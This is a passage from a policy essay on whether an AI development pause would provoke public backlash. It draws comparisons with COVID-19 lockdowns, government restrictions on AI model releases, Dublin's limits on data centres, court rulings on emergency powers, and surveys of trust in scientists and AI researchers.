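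The order had several features that people resented in pandemic restrictions. It came without public warning, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost a product for very little extra safety.

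But Anthropic's other models stayed available during the restriction. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lockdown fatigue took months to build, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would react to a long withdrawal. It does show that a government can take a leading model away from its users overnight, even without the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act.

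Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable's safeguards, which make the model refuse some requests, were too broad. A refusal interrupts someone in the middle of a task, so small restrictions inside a product may cause more day-to-day irritation than a halt to training would.

### When companies had to wait

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). At first, only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) attributed the request to security concerns. Much like the bookkeeper during a pause on training, ordinary users lost nothing they already had.

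However, they were not all in the same position. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This may be reasonable for a few weeks. If it became routine, a law firm or software company without approval could see a rival using a better model and question why the rival had been approved. Licensing could then cause the kind of resentment that unequal pandemic rules did, even though most people would never notice the delay.

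The restrictions also affected the debate about a pause. They made one participant in an online discussion that summer somewhat less doubtful that governments could restrain AI quickly. An opponent of a pause said one had already begun and predicted that its supporters would next demand a halt to development and eventually try to make it permanent. People who already distrust the government may see a short delay as the start of a much longer one, as many opponents of lockdowns did after the first extension.

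Limits on data centres around Dublin lasted far longer. By early 2022 the national grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centres in the area, and it did not expect to resume before 2028. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes combined. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) describes the Dublin limits as an attempt to pause new connections for several years, and criticises such measures as blunt and reactive.

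Pressure to lift the limits came mostly from industry and from politicians who wanted the investment. Dublin residents kept their online services, many of which could run in data centres elsewhere, and had some reason to welcome a policy that protected the electricity supply. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy that allows new data centres to connect if they can match their demand with their own generation or storage and get most of their power from renewable sources.

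Dublin supports the view that people will tolerate a long restriction if it does not bind them. But it was an easy case, because the city already had dozens of data centres, all of which could keep running, and a shortage of grid capacity is easier to demonstrate than a risk from future AI. People in a poor town that had been promised its first large employer in years would have much more to lose.

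### As AI becomes harder to do without

All of these restraints came before AI was essential to most people's lives, and restrictions will probably become more disruptive. In mid-2025, 40% of American employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, nearly twice the share of two years earlier. Two-thirds of doctors told the American Medical Association they used it in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to put AI into everyday public services so that people can see its benefits. If governments do this, withdrawing a model could delay a benefit payment or a hospital appointment for someone who has never knowingly used AI.

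This makes withdrawal much more disruptive. A pause on training would instead affect most people through the economy, as in the market crash that Leicht fears. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for nearly all US economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he thought other activity would have replaced some of that growth without the AI boom. By the end of that year, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, in which millions of Americans hold retirement savings.

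After a crash, some people would blame investors for creating a bubble, rather than blaming the pause. But AI companies would have a strong incentive to explain how the pause was connected to the crash, and politicians who opposed the pause would repeat that explanation.

Medicine could also make the harm from a pause visible, because patients sometimes know which treatment they are missing. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, because they believed its caution was killing people who could not wait for drug trials. They knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and the agency soon gave seriously ill patients earlier access to some unapproved drugs. If an AI company could name a disease that its next model was likely to help cure, patients might organise against a pause in the same way,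 and they would be much harder to dismiss than investors.

The history of nuclear power suggests that people can also tolerate large losses for decades. The Tony Blair Institute argues that public anxiety and hasty political decisions after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held back the industry and left the world with higher emissions and less resilient energy systems. It presents this as a warning about restrictions on AI. But few voters punished politicians for reactors that were never built, because people still had electricity. A pause on AI would similarly be easiest to sustain if existing models kept working and no identifiable group of people was waiting for the next model.

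## How the restrictions are remembered and what happened to the powers behind them

A pause that left existing models in use might anger few people, but its supporters would still have to explain what it had achieved. Governments have struggled to do this for the pandemic restrictions. Everyone could see that schools were closed, but experts still disagree about how many deaths the closures prevented. American legislators and judges have since cut back some of the powers that officials used in 2020 and 2021.

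### A success that looks like a false alarm

Nobody can observe the harm that a precaution prevents. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the next AI models will cause a disaster, and that a two-year pause would certainly prevent it. In nine cases out of ten the pause would be unnecessary, and in the tenth it would save many lives. But in all ten the public would see two years of delay and no disaster. Someone who said afterwards that there would have been no disaster anyway would probably be right, even if pausing was the right decision given the risk.

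The year 2000 computer problem left this kind of doubt. Governments and businesses spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on January 1. Engineers said the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed out that Italy had done much less and also had few failures.

If voters give no credit for prevention, politicians have a reason to neglect it. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes for the president's party in about 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, brought no measurable gain, although the paper estimated that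 each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Each year, the government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The unseen benefit is only one possible explanation, and Healy and Malhotra could not test it directly. They found that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but not relief that served everyone, such as clearing debris, even though voters could see the cleared streets. Voters may therefore have preferred money to public works. Spending on airport security, however, is consistent with the unseen benefit explanation. Governments invested heavily in it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Healy and Malhotra note that passengers can see it in a way that they cannot see most disaster preparation.

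Voters might also want prevention but not know when they are getting it. In 2021, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief afterwards (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Of these, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Reading arguments for either option somewhat reduced support for the other, by about the same amount in each case.

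Gilens and colleagues think politicians may get no reward for prevention because they seldom publicise it. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. They also found that ballot measures to pay for disaster prevention passed about as often as others, so people seem to mean what they tell pollsters about prevention.

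Looking back, even the groups most sceptical of prevention mostly thought the government had spent too little on preparing for a pandemic. Many people who resented the restrictions evidently still cared about pandemics. But these questions were about spending. People who would happily pay for a new levee, which doesn't force businesses to close, might still resent a lockdown or an AI pause that did as much good.

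### Memories that fit present opinions

People cannot see what a precaution prevented, and their memories of how dangerous things seemed at the time are unreliable. The errors depend on which side people took. For *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (2023), Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues asked 1,644 Germans in late 2022 to recall survey answers they had given in 2020 or early 2021, then compared the memories with the original answers.

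Vaccinated people had rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but remembered rating it 4.30. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, the more they overstated their earlier rating. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with their choice remembered their ratings as lower than they had been. People's memories of how much they had trusted the government and scientists were also biased towards their current opinions. People with more distorted memories had more extreme views, whether positive or negative, of how politicians had handled the pandemic.

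The researchers then tried to correct the errors. Telling people that others misremember the pandemic did not help, and neither did a lottery for €100 in which accurate answers improved the odds. A larger incentive, with a €25 prize available to each person, reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. It made no significant difference to how well people remembered the time of day they had taken the first survey, which nobody has a reason to distort. This suggests that people were partly remembering what suited them. However, Sprengholz and colleagues could not tell how far people's opinions had changed their memories and how far the reverse was true.

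In a further survey of 5,121 people in ten countries, the share who strongly wanted to punish politicians for their handling of the pandemic ranged from 19% in Sweden to 49% in Mexico. The share who felt the same about scientists ranged from 12% in Sweden to 27% in Italy. People who thought the political response had been inappropriate were much more likely to want punishment, and in every country except Japan they were less willing to follow the rules in a future pandemic. Yet on average, people in all ten countries judged the response mildly favourably. Swedes judged it most favourably, perhaps because their government had imposed lighter restrictions than most.

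The same thing could happen after an AI pause. Some supporters would remember being more frightened than they were, and some opponents would remember never having believed the warnings. Officials could publish what they knew when they made the decision. That would help an inquiry but might do little to correct voters' memories, since even paying people to remember accurately only partly worked.

### Two estimates of what lockdowns achieved

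Two of the best-known estimates of what lockdowns achieved in the spring of 2020 differ by a factor of several hundred. Better evidence could in principle settle the question, which can't be resolved from people's memories.

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) covers 11 countries up to May 4, 2020. It uses recorded deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus several weeks earlier, and from this calculates the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. It fell from about 3.8 at the start to 0.66 by early May.

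They then calculated how many people would have died if the reproduction number had stayed at its starting level. That figure exceeded their estimate of actual deaths by 3.1 million, and they attributed the difference to government measures. They also estimated that lockdowns alone had reduced transmission by 81%.

The main weakness is the assumption that people would have carried on as normal without government measures. Many would have stayed at home once hospitals filled up, as Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge. They call the scenario without measures "illustrative only", but note that it also leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. Flaxman was less cautious in public, saying in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* that it was clear the measures had saved about that many lives. According to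 *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian government later used the research in court to defend its policy, which it said had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

Sweden is a problem for the claim about lockdowns in particular, because it restricted public events but never locked down, and its epidemic slowed too. Critics who reran the code found that, in the model, the ban on public events reduced transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Governments had introduced their measures so close together that it was impossible to tell from the deaths which one had worked, and the model tended to attribute the effect to whichever came last. The measures may still have worked as a group.

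In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024) combined existing studies instead of building a model. They used only studies that compared changes in deaths between places with stricter and milder rules, which excluded the work of Flaxman and colleagues. Their searches found 19,646 studies, of which 22 could go into the final analysis. Eight of these used an index of how strict each government's rules were. Together, they suggest that the average lockdown reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% compared with recommendations alone, or about 6,000 deaths avoided in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June 2020.

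The eight studies behind this average disagree widely. One found that lockdowns had cut deaths by 35%, and another found that they had increased deaths by 12%. Herby and colleagues gave more weight to more precise studies, so three studies with small effects account for about three-quarters of the total weight. The unweighted average is an 8.9% reduction. *Did lockdowns work?*, a 2023 book by the same economists, also gives a 10.7% reduction based on studies of specific measures such as school closures. This would mean about 23,000 deaths avoided in Europe.

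Critics object most to the economists' definition of a lockdown as any policy with at least one compulsory measure. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that by this definition Britain would still be in lockdown as long as people with COVID-19 had to isolate. The objection is fair, because a mask rule and an order to stay at home are very different policies, though Ferguson is hardly neutral, since he helped to write the paper with the 3.1 million estimate.

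The two estimates conflict less than they appear to because they use different baselines. Flaxman and colleagues compared what happened with a world in which nobody changed their behaviour, while Herby and colleagues compared the average lockdown with official advice to be careful. If most people would have stayed at home voluntarily, government measures could look very effective in the first comparison and nearly useless in the second. American phone records partly support this, since a governor's recommendation kept people at home about as much as a later order did. Herby and colleagues also accept that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to convince people that the danger was serious.

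Few people who heard the figures heard these qualifications. According to the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, Fox News and the Daily Mail promoted the economists' first version in 2022 as a "Johns Hopkins study" proving that lockdowns had reduced deaths by only 0.2%. People could quote either 3.1 million lives saved or a 0.2% reduction in deaths, depending on whether they wanted to defend lockdowns or condemn them. The argument continues. In March 2026, Herby disputed other researchers' estimates for Sweden in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on COVID-19 Policy*.

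### What inquiries and the public concluded

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that American institutions failed to debate the restrictions honestly. Macedo and Lee point out that official pandemic plans written before 2020 had warned that the evidence for widespread closures was weak and that the costs would be high. Governments then adopted closures without properly weighing those costs, and many experts treated colleagues who objected as dangerous. Macedo and Lee also find that Democratic states, which generally had longer and stricter restrictions, did not have clearly lower death rates than Republican ones until vaccines became available.

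Critics replied that comparing states in this way proves little. The virus reached crowded places such as New York first, before doctors knew how to treat it, and states with worse outbreaks had more reason to impose strict rules. Some also thought the book was too hard on officials who had to act within days. These are good objections to the comparison between states, but they don't answer the complaint about debate, because officials can make a reasonable decision and still be wrong to silence people who question it.

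In November 2025 the chair of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported that the British governments had done "too little, too late". She rejected the claim that they were wrong to lock down on March 23, 2020, saying that by then they had no real alternative. The inquiry found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, and that introducing milder measures sooner still might have avoided a lockdown altogether. It also described the severe harm that lockdown did to children and the economy.

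The 23,000 figure came from modelling at Imperial College London, so people who distrust the university's earlier estimate tend to distrust this one too. Herby and colleagues left out studies that looked only at timing, so their results cannot show whether an earlier lockdown would have worked better. Hallett's conclusion that prompt, mild measures can prevent harsher ones later is close to what supporters of an early AI pause believe. It is also hard to prove to voters, because a government that had avoided a lockdown by following her advice could not have shown that one would otherwise have happened.

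The public is less hostile to the restrictions than people arguing about AI often assume. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 44% of Americans said that restrictions on public activity in their area had been about right, 38% would have preferred fewer, and 18% would have preferred more. Most Republicans wanted fewer. In a 2024 poll by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 70% of American adults said that mask requirements in shops and businesses had been a good idea, and 56% said so of school closures. British polls around the fifth anniversary of the first lockdown found that most people still thought it had been justified.

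Most Americans do not remember the restrictions as a mistake, though a large minority do. This counts against the claim that strict precautions inevitably turn the public against them. But legislators can change the law without majority public support, and many acted while the restrictions were still in force.

### Powers that officials lost

Roger Bate, who came to distrust AI regulation because of the pandemic, expects governments to keep emergency powers for as long as they can. Herby and colleagues cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who similarly argued that government grows in each emergency and never fully shrinks back. In the United States, however, the pandemic mostly reduced public health powers.

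At least 30 states passed laws limiting public health authority between 2020 and March 2023, according to a count by Lauren Weber and Joel Achenbach in The Washington Post. Republicans controlled the legislatures in nearly all of those states. In North Dakota, state officials can no longer order people to wear masks. In Ohio, local health officials can no longer quarantine people who were exposed to a disease but are not known to be ill. Other states now require a governor to get the legislature's approval before extending an emergency. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment that ends emergency declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

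Title 42, a public health power that let border officials turn away migrants, fits Bate's prediction better. The Trump administration began using it in March 2020, and the policy lasted until May 2023. Several Republican-led states that opposed other pandemic measures went to court to keep this one. People's tolerance for emergency powers seems to depend on what governments use them for.

Courts also imposed limits. In September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions so that tenants would not have to move into crowded homes or shelters. It relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In June 2021 the Supreme Court let the ban stand for its last few weeks, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that extending it would require a new law. Congress did not pass one, but the agency issued a slightly narrower ban. The Court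 blocked it that August by six votes to three, saying that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency so much power.

The Court used similar reasoning in January 2022, when it blocked the rule requiring large employers to have their workers, about 84 million people, vaccinated or tested. A workplace safety agency had based the rule on a 1970 law, which the majority said covered dangers at work, not a disease that people could catch anywhere. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to allow the vaccination mandate for health workers, because Congress had told the health department to protect patients in facilities that receive federal money.

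In August 2025 the federal government weakened its defences against a future pandemic in another way. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. The projects were worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed and warned that the country would lose one of its fastest ways to produce a vaccine against a new virus.

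### What the backlash caused

The state laws are the clearest result of the backlash. Legislators passed many of them during the restrictions and cited the restrictions as the reason. Party rivalry explains some of the laws, because Republican legislatures in states such as Kansas and Pennsylvania faced Democratic governors. It cannot explain the law in Ohio, where a Republican legislature overrode Republican governor Mike DeWine's veto in March 2021 to give itself the power to cancel health orders. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, also helped by circulating one to limit emergency powers.

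The Supreme Court rulings have causes older than the backlash. Conservative judges had argued for years that agencies should not make major policy under vague laws, and the Court had applied a version of this idea to tobacco in 2000. After the pandemic, the Court also applied it to power plant emissions and student debt. The restrictions gave the judges new cases, but the judges probably would have ruled much the same way without any public anger.

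Kennedy's decision was only partly a result of the backlash. He had campaigned against vaccines since 2005, and he became health secretary because he had supported Trump in the 2024 election. But anger about vaccine mandates had brought him a much larger following, and it made mRNA a target for politicians who had never shown any interest in it. The anger was also misdirected, in a sense, because vaccines had made the other restrictions easier to lift. In a backlash against an AI pause, politicians might similarly punish those they held responsible by cutting funding for AI safety research, including the work that would let a pause end sooner.

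### Whether anyone would see what a pause prevented

During the pandemic, people could count deaths and compare countries. A worldwide AI pause would leave no country to compare with, and a pause in only one country would make the comparison misleading. If China continued developing AI and nothing terrible happened within two years, Americans might conclude that their pause had been pointless, even if China had only been lucky. If something terrible did happen in China, it might also reach the United States and make the pause seem to have failed.

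Some AI measures would leave more evidence of the danger than others. If models needed a license before release, a rejected model would already exist, so inspectors could show what it was able to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A pause on training would leave nothing to test because the model would not exist. This gives licensing a political advantage, although it would not protect anyone from a model that caused harm during training or testing.

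Even a demonstration would not settle the matter. When the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Fable 5's security flaw was, the public could not easily tell who was right. Supporters of a pause could show part of its value by promising to produce something during it, such as a reliable test for dangerous behaviour. People could then judge the pause by whether the test existed at the end, even if they didn't know what harm the pause had prevented. But if the test was not finished, the failure would be public too.

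### Emergency orders and laws with an end date

A president who wanted to stop frontier training quickly would probably use an emergency order, because Congress rarely acts within weeks. The first question would be which law allowed it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power. An order to halt AI training under an old, general law could fail for the same reason as the ban on evictions, and AI companies could afford excellent lawyers to challenge it.

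A national security justification would improve the government's chances in court. Judges usually defer to presidents more on security than on housing, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review. The government used export controls to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic complied. But those controls cover the transfer of technology to foreigners, so a president would have to stretch them to stop an American company from training a model in Texas with only American employees.

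An order that survived in court could still end with the next election. In October 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Its reporting requirement was a much smaller burden than a pause would be.

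The president who ordered a pause would not necessarily lose that election. Many governors issued unpopular emergency orders in 2020, yet in November 2022 only one sitting governor, Steve Sisolak of Nevada, lost a general election. DeWine won in Ohio by about 25 points. Michigan's supreme court ruled in October 2020 that Gretchen Whitmer had no authority to keep extending her emergency orders without the legislature, but she won by more than ten points. These results suggest that officials can win reelection even after losing their emergency powers. They don't show that voters approved of the restrictions, because voters had other concerns by then, including abortion and inflation.

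A law passed by Congress would answer the main legal objection, that Congress had not authorized the ban. Companies might still claim that a ban on training violated their rights, for example to free speech or to compensation for lost property. Eviction bans offer a rough comparison. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from homes with federal support for 120 days. That ban lasted the full 120 days, while courts struck down the health agency's later ban. However, the first ban covered fewer landlords and ended sooner, so landlords had less reason to challenge it.

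A future president could not cancel such a law alone. It might also have more public support, because elected representatives from both parties would have had to vote for it. Swiss voters approved their country's COVID-19 law in three referendums between June 2021 and June 2023, each time with about 60% in favour. The most disputed part of the law at the second vote, in November 2021, was the COVID certificate, and its opponents had a chance to defeat it and lost. Much of the law provided financial aid, though, which must have made it easier to support.

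An end date would reassure people who fear that a temporary AI pause would become permanent, but only if they believed it. In March 2020 the White House issued its "15 Days to Slow the Spread" guidelines, then extended them by a month. Opponents of lockdowns still quote the slogan as proof that officials cannot be trusted. A law could make the pause harder to extend by requiring Congress to vote for any extension. It could also state the conditions for lifting the pause early, such as a test that outside evaluators had shown to work. A condition like "when AI is safe" would be no use, because each side could interpret it as it wanted.

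Denmark came close to combining these features. Under its 2021 epidemic law, the strictest powers applied only while the government classified COVID-19 as a critical threat to society, and a parliamentary committee could block that classification. The government let the classification lapse in September 2021, brought it back in November when infections rose, and ended it again the following February. Danes had unusually high trust in their government throughout, so a similar American law might not work as well. But lifting the restrictions promptly the first time probably made it easier to bring some back.

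The disadvantage of an end date is that a pause could expire while the danger remained. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, then let the ban lapse in 2004. If an AI pause needed a new vote after two years, 41 senators could end it by blocking the renewal bill, and their best argument would be that the feared harm had not happened.

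## Whether lost trust in experts extends to AI researchers

If Congress had to renew an AI pause after two quiet years, AI researchers would probably have to persuade voters that the danger remained, because few voters can judge a frontier model for themselves. Epidemiologists and doctors had a similar task in 2020, and many Americans now trust them less than they did then. Some people who expect a backlash think this distrust will extend to AI researchers.

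### What Americans lost confidence in

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the share with at least a fair amount, as reported by Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
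| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points in 20 months and has hardly moved since, while Democrats' confidence dipped later and has recovered. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% before the pandemic to 55% in November 2020, then fell back to 44%. The share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence fell from 27% to 13%.

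Some of this loss of trust began before the pandemic. In 2019 Republicans were already much less likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) finds that Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did fifty years ago. The pandemic widened the gap from nine points to 27.

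SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says* reported that overall confidence in scientists was 76% in 2016 and had risen ten points by 2019. The 2025 figure is therefore close to the one from 2016. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including journalists, police officers and religious leaders, so some Americans may have been turning against institutions in general.

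Other polls give a mixed picture of the recovery. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, found that 83% of adults had confidence in scientists in January 2026, the highest figure in its polls since 2020. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) found that 55% agreed that scientists are trustworthy in February 2026, down from 67% three years earlier. The share who disagreed barely changed, because most of those who stopped agreeing chose the neutral answer.

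Trust in the federal health agencies has kept falling, from about 75% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026). The agencies' new leaders probably explain this more than lockdowns do, since 67% of people still had confidence in the agencies' career scientists.

Doctors and hospitals lost the most trust. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 443,455 American adults between April 2020 and January 2024 for *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% to 40.1%, with substantial declines in every demographic group.

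That comparison probably exaggerates the lasting damage, because trust in doctors was unusually high in April 2020. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, then fell to 56% by 2023. Perlis and colleagues also changed their question in August 2022, from whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing about COVID-19 to whether they would do what is right in general. People who answered both versions gave similar answers, but the wording could still have affected the measured level of trust somewhat. Most people who no longer trusted doctors a lot still trusted them to some extent. In 2023 only about 11% trusted them a little or not at all.

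The party gap is also far from universal. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people in late 2022 and 2023. In most countries, they found no clear link between trust in scientists and political views. In some, including several in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, people on the right trusted scientists more. They suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than whether voters are conservative. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which they call moderately high, and no country had low trust overall. But they measured trust only once, so the survey cannot show how much trust each country lost during the pandemic.

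### How people rate AI scientists

The best test of whether distrust has spread comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked a panel of American adults, run by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the same 13 questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The questions cover whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work benefits people. Answers run from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable. About 1,500 to 1,700 people took part each time.

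| Average rating | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Have their mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| *Gap between liberals and conservatives, all questions* | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

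People rated AI scientists lowest overall. They thought AI scientists were fairly competent and about as likely as climate scientists to have their mistakes caught. They were much less sure that AI scientists shared their values or could be trusted, and they worried most about unintended consequences. Ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason for the low ratings.

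Conservatives do not seem to have simply extended their distrust of health experts to AI scientists. The gap between conservatives' and liberals' ratings of AI scientists was only a third as large as the gap for other scientists, and it had shrunk from 0.48 the year before. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists. Watching Fox News was associated with lower ratings of climate scientists and of scientists in general, but in 2025 it had no significant association with ratings of AI scientists.

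Both liberals and conservatives rate AI scientists poorly. The gap between the two groups narrows from 0.85 for scientists in general to 0.28 for AI scientists because liberals mark AI scientists down by about 0.57 points more than conservatives do. AI researchers therefore can't count on the goodwill that liberals have towards other scientists.

Low ratings may not weaken the case for restrictions, though. Someone who thinks AI science replaces old problems with new ones already agrees with part of what worried researchers say. The questions did not distinguish scientists who build AI from those who warn about it, so some of the low ratings may come from the same distrust of AI companies that leads people to want restrictions.

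People who distrust science are at least as worried about AI as everyone else, according to a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey et al., 2026) grouped respondents by how much authority they gave to science, based on their trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science benefits society. Among those who gave science the least authority, 53% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who gave it the most.

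Only 32% of the group that gave science the least authority supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 62% of the group that gave it the most. Support for industry funding was 42% and 65%, respectively. If this is typical, the people most hostile to experts may be easy to persuade that AI is dangerous but hard to persuade that the government should fund safety research during a pause.

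All of these surveys took place before September 2026, when several AI company leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown. The Annenberg survey of February 2026 compared vaccine scientists with other scientists but did not ask about AI scientists. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. This partisan gap is small compared with the one over scientists, but we can't infer from it whom people would believe about a pause.

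Republicans may also be less distrustful of scientists who work in business. In a survey by the Survey Center on American Life (2023), Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats of academic science, but about equally confident in research by private industry (58% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats). Many leading AI researchers work for companies, so Republicans may distrust them less than they distrust professors.

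AI researchers could lose this advantage by asking for new laws. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in making policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). A Republican might accept a researcher's warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, but object when the same researcher told Congress to ban the model. The partisan gap in trust can become large when a field's findings are tied to policies that one party dislikes, as it has for climate scientists.

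### Warnings from people who sell the product

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it and make money from it, whereas the health officials who recommended lockdowns had no commercial stake in them. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% for business leaders. Voters could see Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a scientist or a business leader, since he trained as a physicist and runs one of the world's most valuable companies.

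Many people already distrust medical experts over money. Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals to explain why. The most common reason, given by 35%, was that doctors and hospitals put money before patients. In the Annenberg survey of February 2026, 43% of Americans did not trust medical scientists to be open about who pays for their work.

But accusations of greed don't always make people distrust scientists. Critics have repeatedly claimed, without evidence, that scientists working on childhood vaccines are motivated by profit, but Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 69% of Americans trusted vaccine scientists at least a moderate amount, about the same share as for scientists in general.

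Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of the charge that AI companies warn about AI out of self-interest. One is that the warnings are advertising, because a model capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. Another is that talk of extinction distracts journalists from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that the companies want regulatory capture and hope to get smaller rivals banned.

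Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, thinks all of these claims are clearly false. His main evidence is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He relies on a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

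The survey is good evidence that the worry did not start as a marketing campaign, but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. People who know how to build AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting their effects, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. In the 2023 edition, the share who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. A sceptic could add that Grace wants a pause as soon as possible, although the researchers chose their own answers.

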